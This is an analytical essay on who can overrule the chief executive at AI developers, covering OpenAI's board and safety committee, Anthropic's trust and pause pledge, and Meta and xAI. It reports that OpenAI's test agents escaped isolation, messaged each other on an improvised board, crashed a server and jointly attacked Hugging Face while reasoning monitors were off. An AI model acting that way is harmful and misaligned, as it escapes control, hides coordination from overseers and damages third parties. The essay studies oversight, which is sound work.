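If they did, they should have had good reasons for distrust well before November 2023, and acting on those reasons earlier should have been easier. There is some evidence for both. Most of the incidents that Toner describes took place in the winter of 2022–23. When ChatGPT came out, Microsoft had not yet made its 2023 investment of $10 billion, and employees' shares were worth far less. The board would probably have met weaker resistance if it had dismissed Altman that winter.

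But the board would have had a weaker case if it had acted earlier, because the executives' complaints and Sutskever's memos came only the following autumn. The directors did have options short of dismissal, such as requiring the panel to send its decisions straight to them once they learned that Altman had misreported its approvals. McCauley heard about India from an employee in passing, which suggests that the directors had no direct channel from the panel at the time.

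### Could the board have enforced its decision?

Another explanation is that the directors were right to lose trust in Altman but lacked the power to enforce his dismissal. If so, we would expect some people who believed the accusations to have backed his return anyway. Sutskever and Murati both signed the staff letter calling for his return, though neither seems to have decided that the accusations were false. In 2026, Sutskever confirmed what he had written about Altman and said he had changed sides to save the company. Murati later testified that Altman had misled her.

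The directors had formal authority over Altman, but OpenAI could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and it could lose both if he left. This explanation for the board's reversal is hard to test because the directors never gave the staff their evidence. Most of the employees who signed the letter were choosing between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. Some might have chosen differently if they had seen the memos, though they would still have had a financial reason to support him because they had shares to sell.

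### Was the evidence thin?

The directors had more evidence than they showed anyone at the time. Their critics thought that they had little and explained themselves badly. The journalist Kara Swisher called them "a clod of a board", according to Marcus, who defended them in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. Even after leaving the board, the directors at first struggled to give particulars, as the critics would have expected. *Turmoil at OpenAI* (2023) noted with some scorn that in December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal only that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and help it achieve its mission. But in 2024 she described specific incidents, and in 2026 four former insiders testified under oath about Altman's honesty.

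How strongly Altman's omissions showed that he was unreliable depends on how many of his other reports were accurate, which the directors may not have known. Suppose one chief executive in twenty is seriously unreliable and gives the board a false account of 40 per cent of the matters he reports on, while the rest do so 10 per cent of the time, mostly through carelessness. If the directors check three of his reports and all three are false, the chance that he is one of the unreliable ones rises from 5 per cent to 77 per cent. If they check ten and only those three are false, the chance is about 16 per cent. OpenAI's directors heard about Altman's omissions mainly from people who were unhappy with them, and people are unlikely to tell a director when a briefing was accurate.

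The complaints also overlapped. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that most of the examples in his memo had come from Murati, so the memo and her own testimony are not two independent sources. A short inquiry, with an outside lawyer comparing a sample of Altman's briefings with the company's records, would have helped with both problems and given the directors something to show the staff. But it would have been hard to keep secret from Altman, and Toner says the directors feared he would undermine them as soon as he suspected anything.

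The directors probably had good reason to distrust Altman. Their decision to remove him was already hard to enforce, and their silence made enforcing it almost impossible. The evidence that they should have acted sooner is weaker, although they could have started checking Altman's reports earlier.

### Toner's view and the best case against it

Toner had not changed her mind by January 2026, when she said in an SRF interview (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*) that the directors were not getting the information they needed to make sure the company did the right thing, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. She now wants AI companies to disclose how they make decisions and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

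A critic could accept all of her facts and still think the dismissal was a mistake. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, based on technology already available to developers, and few people there expected it to become famous, so Altman could reasonably have thought the board did not need to hear about it first. Microsoft carried out the India test. Murati caught the false statement about the lawyers, so an internal check worked in that case. No director has claimed that any of this led to the release of a dangerous model.

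The critic's best argument comes from Toner's own proposal. If independent auditors can make up for a chief executive whom directors do not trust, the directors could have hired some in 2023 and kept Altman. She would probably answer that auditors would have depended on his staff for access, and that he would have had the same reasons to mislead them as he had to mislead the board. That may be true, but the directors could have made access a condition of keeping his job. If he had refused, they would have had a reason to dismiss him that they could explain to the staff in one sentence.

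## Has OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee been an independent check?

In 2023, OpenAI's directors went from privately doubting Altman straight to dismissing him. Since 2024 they have had a less drastic option, because the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a single release while leaving the chief executive in his job. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice. Outsiders do not know which models it delayed or why, or whether it heard any of the warnings that came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

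### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, when the company had just begun training a new model. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the head of security, so Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine places. The committee could make recommendations to the full board but could not delay anything itself.

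The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Two more directors joined it over the summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI still listed Altman as a member when Kolter joined.

After the review, the committee recommended that it become independent, and in September 2024 the board agreed. Altman and Taylor left, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, so the committee had no employees as members. It could now join the full board in delaying a release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also said the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams and would approve a new framework setting the criteria for launches.

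So the chief executive no longer helped write the advice the board received about his own decisions. But D'Angelo was the only member who had been on the board that dismissed Altman. The other three had been appointed by sitting directors and knew what had happened to their predecessors.

### What the 2025 agreements added

OpenAI then set out to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for commitments. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The safety committee stayed with the Foundation.

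The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what the committee can do and what it is entitled to:

- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model is below the company's own danger thresholds.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
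- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend every meeting of the company's board. He receives whatever that board regularly receives, and anything else it gets about AI safety.
- The Foundation can call on the company's staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

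*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements made it harder for OpenAI to remove those powers quietly.

The approval right could matter a great deal because OpenAI's published framework lets a release go ahead if the committee stays silent. Under an approval right, a launch should wait until the directors agree, so in the opening example, a committee that had not finished reading its papers would hold up the launch by doing nothing. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as relating to safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and advocates from two nonprofit groups, concluded that outsiders therefore do not know what approval rights the committee has in practice. The committee's approval may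 be needed to restart a risky test, or only to release a model. The strongest measure the agreements mention is halting a release, and they do not mention halting training.

Kolter's right to information also has a gap, because what he receives under that clause depends on what executives give the company's board. If they don't tell that board about an escaped AI agent, the clause doesn't entitle him to hear about it. He can ask for more information, but he would first have to suspect that something had happened.

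California and Delaware also obtained a rule limiting what the company's directors and the committee's members may consider when they deal with safety and security. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same rule.

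If a month's delay would cost the company $1 billion in sales, the rule bars a director from weighing that loss against the safety benefit. She could still argue that the money would have paid for safety research, or that a less careful rival would win the customers, because both arguments are about the mission. An outsider could catch a breach only by learning what the directors said to one another. The rule also covers only directors, so it does not apply to an engineer deciding whether to restart a test.

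### Overlapping boards and missing staff

When O'Brien interviewed Kolter in November 2025, the committee's other three members also sat on the company's board. By September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also on the company's board. So when the Foundation oversees the company, nearly all of its directors are overseeing a board they sit on.

Not For Private Gain counted six of OpenAI's ten directors as having commercial ties to the company or its market. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. The two newest directors, who joined in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Of the six, only D'Angelo was on the committee that OpenAI announced in 2024, so the committee has fewer business ties than the full board.

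On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government body that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

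The agreements required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served only on its board, and Christiano appears to meet that requirement. Delaware asked for at least two such directors, including the committee's chair, and he is the second. California asked for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, which could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in 2025. In its announcement, the Foundation linked his appointment to the commitments but did not explicitly say that it met this one.

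*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) suggests that its author is not inclined to defer. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but warned that these estimates were subjective. He also thought the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

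Christiano and Kolter can read technical evidence that most directors would not understand, but they have other jobs and need someone to find that evidence for them. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and as of September it had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk v. Altman that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

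In principle, the Foundation could fix this itself, since its board decides which of the company's staff and resources it reasonably needs. But in the summer of 2026, nine of the ten board members who would have had to insist on getting them were also directors of the company. Staff on loan from the company would also go back to working for its executives afterwards, so the committee would do better to hire a few people of its own.

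### The delays Kolter described

In his 2025 interview, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He partly answered the question under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk v. Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

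Kolter's account is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what it gets. He says its questions repeatedly changed what happened, which is one sign of real review. His reference to a "final review" also suggests that the committee looks at major models before launch, regardless of what the published framework requires.

Kolter had a motive to make the committee sound effective, because Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. But Kolter was under oath, and the company's records could have contradicted him.

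OpenAI has not disclosed how many releases the committee reviewed, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from his testimony. If the committee reviewed ten releases between September 2024 and May 2026, two formal requests would be a rate of 20 per cent, eight times the rate at which the Israeli boards went against their chief executives. If it reviewed forty, the rate would be 5 per cent. Either rate would be high for a board, but would not necessarily mean that the committee was strict.

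Kolter did not identify the models, the length of the delays or what the committee was waiting for. These details matter more than the rate because, without them, his testimony is consistent with two different situations. If a shortage of computing power had already delayed a launch by a month, a formal request for two more weeks of testing would not have delayed it further, and executives would have had no reason to object. If the committee instead made Altman miss a date he had announced, the lack of objection would be strong evidence that he accepts its authority.

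These delays all concerned models the company wanted to release, but the committee's hardest test, in July 2026, did not involve a release.

### What reached the committee before the Hugging Face attack?

The attack grew out of tests in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Staff had several chances to stop it. Not For Private Gain assembled most of this sequence from OpenAI's reports and from press coverage.

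| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | They began to exchange messages on an improvised board, although they were supposed to be isolated | One team noticed but did not understand what it meant |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continued | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | They crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it, erasing the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
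| The following weekend | About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face | The company did not notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out |

Ten weeks passed between the agents' first messages and OpenAI's announcement. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as saying it knew its models were responsible "after investigating" an incident that Hugging Face had disclosed the week before. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests.

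It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. It could hardly have learned much from the first, because the staff who saw the messages did not grasp their importance. On 27 June and 7 July, however, people inside OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong and chose to carry on. Both decisions concerned model development, which the committee oversees, and there was time to call Kolter before each one.

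It seems more likely that nobody told him, because the briefings OpenAI had promised the committee concerned major releases. One OpenAI employee also admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and people seldom call a director about something that has come to seem routine. In that case, the committee didn't get information when it most needed it. It would be worse for the committee's reputation if somebody did tell him and the committee deferred to the staff, who turned out to be wrong.

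After the attack, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, also investigated, and published their findings in August. It is normal for directors to oversee such an inquiry, but the committee is badly placed to supervise this one, because a full account would cover what the committee itself had heard in June and July and what it did in response.

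Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents as of September, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report that relays the technology site TechCrunch. OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his view of the company's approach to safety.

### Who decided on the pauses and on Astra?

OpenAI made several costly safety decisions after the attack. These would be strong evidence that the committee was an effective check if it had been responsible for them, but the public record attributes nearly all of them to the company.

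| Decision in 2026 | Who announced it | The committee's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing some training and testing of Astra (August) | The company | None reported |
| Restarting the largest training run (28 August) | The company | None reported |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra (September) | The company | Said to have the last word, but no vote reported |
| Appointing Christiano (9 September) | The Foundation | He became a member |
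| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | The company | None reported |
| Pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models (by October) | The company | None reported |

In August OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that work on them would need the company's strictest security. Work that did not meet that standard stopped until staff moved it to safer systems. OpenAI describes this as its own decision.

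Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for pausing but points out that the company had no rules ready. The 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so it called for an update before any model reached that level. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September without having published the update, and released the model the same week. If the committee's 2024 role in approving the launch criteria extends to this framework, the committee shares responsibility for the gap.

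TechCrunch, as relayed by Cadena 3, reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. Having that power does not establish that the directors voted on Astra, attached conditions or asked for more tests. To outsiders, a release that the committee reviewed and approved would look the same as one it never discussed.

Later that month OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to OpenAI without specifying who in the company made it. In November OpenAI again described the pauses and the hold as steps "we" had taken to pace development.

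That "we" leaves unclear who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Kolter testified about two delays after they had happened, and he had earlier refused to discuss whether any existed, so the committee may have forced one of the 2026 decisions without anyone announcing it. Executives may also have held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse it, because they judged it right themselves, or because of the public alarm after July. Each explanation fits the announcement, so the hold is better evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch than that its directors can make it do so.

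### The researchers who wrote to the committee

A committee without staff depends on employees willing to give it unwelcome information. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it fired them. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company told him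 that he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reported that they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with independent auditors. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to host independent auditors. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

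OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports their statement that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising them. They did not say what the researchers had done, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

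Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts. Companies have good reasons to punish leaks, and OpenAI could not publish the details without exposing its former staff and its own secrets. One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far. ITPro reported that METR and three other organisations signed agreements in November to assess OpenAI from inside.

The committee could resolve more of this dispute than any outsider could. If the researchers are right that board members knew about their contacts with outside groups, those directors already know part of the answer. The committee could also ask an independent reviewer to compare the evidence against the three researchers with the policies in force at the time, and publish the conclusion without confidential details. Press reports mention a reply from the research leaders but none from the committee. If the committee stayed out altogether,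 employees would learn that writing to it offers them little protection, even if the dismissals were justified.

The committee lost another possible source that month. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches, resigned and wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". In a letter in The Atlantic, he argued that the company relies on "trial and error" when it should run more like a nuclear power station. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* summarises his letter. Robinson probably knew better than most people how the documents behind a release were put together, and the committee could have asked him for an exit interview to test its briefings.

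### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. A year earlier, Attorney General Bonta had accepted the Foundation's oversight as one of the conditions of the restructuring. The state alleges that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by making misleading statements and testing unsafely, and that the testing is a public nuisance. It is not suing for breach of the 2025 agreement.

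The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

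If the figure is right, the committee's directors could not sensibly have studied all 80 incidents one by one, but they could have asked for a monthly count and a description of the worst. They would have seen a warning in a rising count for May and June, even if no single incident looked serious to the staff involved. It is not publicly known whether they received any such figures.

The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models were doing. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when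 agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is trivial for a company of this size unless there are hundreds of thousands of violations. The ordered changes would matter more, because they would force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The committee oversees development, so it could arguably have pressed for both already.

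The complaint quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. It takes the sentence word for word from one that Christiano, a member of the committee, published when he joined.

### How much of the criticism holds up?

Not For Private Gain has always been critical of the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, though much better than the original plan. Its review of OpenAI's commitments nevertheless rates the company as compliant on the committee's power to require safeguards, based on Kolter's testimony.

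Their weakest charge concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission. They rate OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but those incidents don't show why anyone made the decisions that led to them. The people who let the tests continue in June may have considered only safety and misjudged the danger, and they were apparently staff, whom the rule does not cover. Showing a breach would require evidence that directors weighed money in a safety decision, and none is public.

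The charge about staffing is stronger. Two formal delays in about twenty months suggest that part-time directors can examine a finished model when the company brings it to them with a launch date. Oversight in July required someone with time to notice that responders had let a suspicious test continue and that staff had restarted it after a crash. Kolter's testimony does not suggest that the committee had such a person. The delays and the attack are therefore consistent, because a committee can review releases seriously and still know very little about what happens in testing.

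No board could fairly have been expected to stop the attack in May, because it fooled OpenAI's own engineers. That defense of the committee is less convincing for July, when staff knew that agents had crashed a server and the remaining question was whether to start again three days later. An outsider with no deadline is well suited to that kind of question, and could have asked for a week's pause without understanding the technical details.

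OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the contract that contains the approval right, the dates of the two formal delays, and the date Kolter first heard that agents had escaped. The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. It had published none by September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover how the committee had used its authority and learned of incidents, but the agreement does not require it to cover either.

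## Who can overrule the chief executive at other AI developers?

OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, and Anthropic gives its board and an outside trust a veto over some decisions. Any four of Anthropic's seven directors could also dismiss the chief executive. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, two founders who no longer run the business hold enough votes to replace the chief executive. At Meta and at SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, nobody can remove the chief executive without his consent.

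Anthropic describes its arrangements in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and in its safety rules, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published their frameworks in 2025 and can revise them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a danger threshold can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. Meta's leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests or safeguards. xAI's makes particular employees responsible for particular dangers. None of these three frameworks requires a vote by directors.

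The table uses three of Anthropic's terms. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of the company's safety policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders that elects some of the company's directors. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Whom they must consult | Who can veto it | Who can remove the chief executive |
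|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside reviewers, in some cases | The board and the Trust, if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk | Any four of the seven directors |
| Google DeepMind | Its management | Internal safety councils | Internal governance bodies, for models that reach a danger threshold | Alphabet's board can remove Sundar Pichai, who can remove Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis |
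| Meta | A leadership team | Research and product teams | Nobody independent of Mark Zuckerberg | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Its management | No outside body | Nobody independent of Elon Musk | Only Musk, while he holds most of the Class B shares |

### Anthropic's Trust and its seven directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that the newest trustee is an astrophysicist. The trustees hold a special class of stock that pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove certain directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Their appointees became a majority of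 the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined.

The Trust's majority on Anthropic's seven-member board depends on a director it can't choose alone. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, from Head Topics, reports that the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

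Dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would take four votes if every director voted. The Trust's three directors would need the support of the seventh director or of one elected by the shareholders. If the trustees thought the seventh director was too close to management, they could not choose a replacement alone.

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves; they can only elect directors who might. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap in 2023 that the trustees cannot dismiss him (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reads the 2026 prospectus the same way.

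The seven co-founders control most of the remaining votes through Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three shareholder directors. Each founder who stays with the company has one vote on how to use that share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. One of the six is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair.

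The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the founders will run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he describes as looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point.

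The trustees have less financial reason to be biased than the executives, but they know much less about the models. Amodei had about 245 million shares at the end of September, counting some options. At the late-November price of $99, they were worth roughly $24 billion. If a delayed launch took 5 per cent off the price, the trustees would lose nothing, while he would lose about $1.2 billion on paper, although he and the other founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity.

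After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Her view seems more accurate now that Trust appointees hold a majority of board seats, since a board majority can dismiss the chief executive at almost any Delaware company.

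Trustees who have the power to overrule a chief executive may not dare to use it. According to a paper described by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's directors damaged safety by trying to protect it, because Altman stayed and the directors and researchers who cared most about safety left. The founders know that trustees who accept this argument will be slow to challenge them.

### What the safety policy leaves to management

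Before 2026, Anthropic's policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He has to agree with Amodei, the chief executive, on safety decisions. As a co-founder, he also votes alongside Amodei in Founder LLC.

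The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 requires regular Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers of its models and give the company's reasons for going ahead. The reports cover both overall and marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve it.

Suppose rivals' models already create a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and a new model would add 0.2 percentage points. Ten such releases in a row would raise the chance to 7 per cent, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. It makes sense to require approval from someone outside management before a developer relies on that argument.

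However, the veto has a large gap, because the executives it is supposed to check also decide, in effect, whether it applies. If management concludes that the overall risk is low, it does not need the marginal argument and so does not need the approval. That conclusion can depend heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

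The Trust gained better access to information in April 2026. It can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. Outside reviewers help most when their mistakes differ from management's, which is more likely if management can't choose them alone. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers and presumably writes the briefings.

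Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members. Directors like these could check some things without technical training. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic reported finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. A committee could ask for a list of such lapses every quarter.

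### Who approved dropping the pledge to pause?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 revision removed that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before the revision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. The board therefore had the formal authority to reject this revision, while the Trust could only give its opinion. The Trust's appointees did not have a majority on the board until Narasimhan joined two months later. Anthropic's public history of the policy records no vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether any director or trustee objected.

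Kaplan defended the change by arguing that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued. A pause by one company might indeed achieve little if a less careful rival would take the lead. But the argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and the two executives who proposed the change were both founders with large shareholdings, so directors had good reason to get a second opinion.

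Critics pointed to Anthropic's fundraising. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that in the same month the company raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Its author accepts that the company's defence has substance, but objects that Anthropic replaced a firm commitment with goals it calls nonbinding. An outside rater had classed an earlier version as "weak" for replacing measurable standards with looser language.

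In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. That was never really in doubt, and it helps a worried director much less than the old promise did. Under the old policy, she could ask management to show that the conditions for a pause had not arisen, whereas now she has to persuade management that a pause is a good idea.

The policy is still in use. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of it shortly before selling shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, meanwhile criticised the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

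### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests and got into real companies' systems without permission. There were three such incidents (Protos, *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*). A month later, the company announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

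Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Amodei postponed the start of pretraining, usually the first stage of building a model, from November to January. He called this a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic would use the time to protect its models against theft and raise its standards for alignment. It moved dozens of employees from building models to security and monitoring, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

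Management appears to have made both decisions. Anthropic announced the August pauses, and Amodei announced the November delay in his own article. No vote by the board or the Trust was reported in either case, though directors may have pressed for either decision in private.

Because Amodei accepted the November delay, Anthropic's board still has somewhat better reason to trust his next recommendation. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but it put off its next models for at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. However, the person who set the length of the delay can also end it, and the delay was not obviously expensive, since Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent when the news came out.

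### When the chief executive controls the votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but controls about 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). He has this control because he holds most of the shares that carry extra votes. Directors can question him, but he can replace any of them at the next election, so they have no credible way to enforce a refusal.

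Other shareholders cannot do much either. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted, and they could not outvote its chief executive. They had identified a serious problem. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

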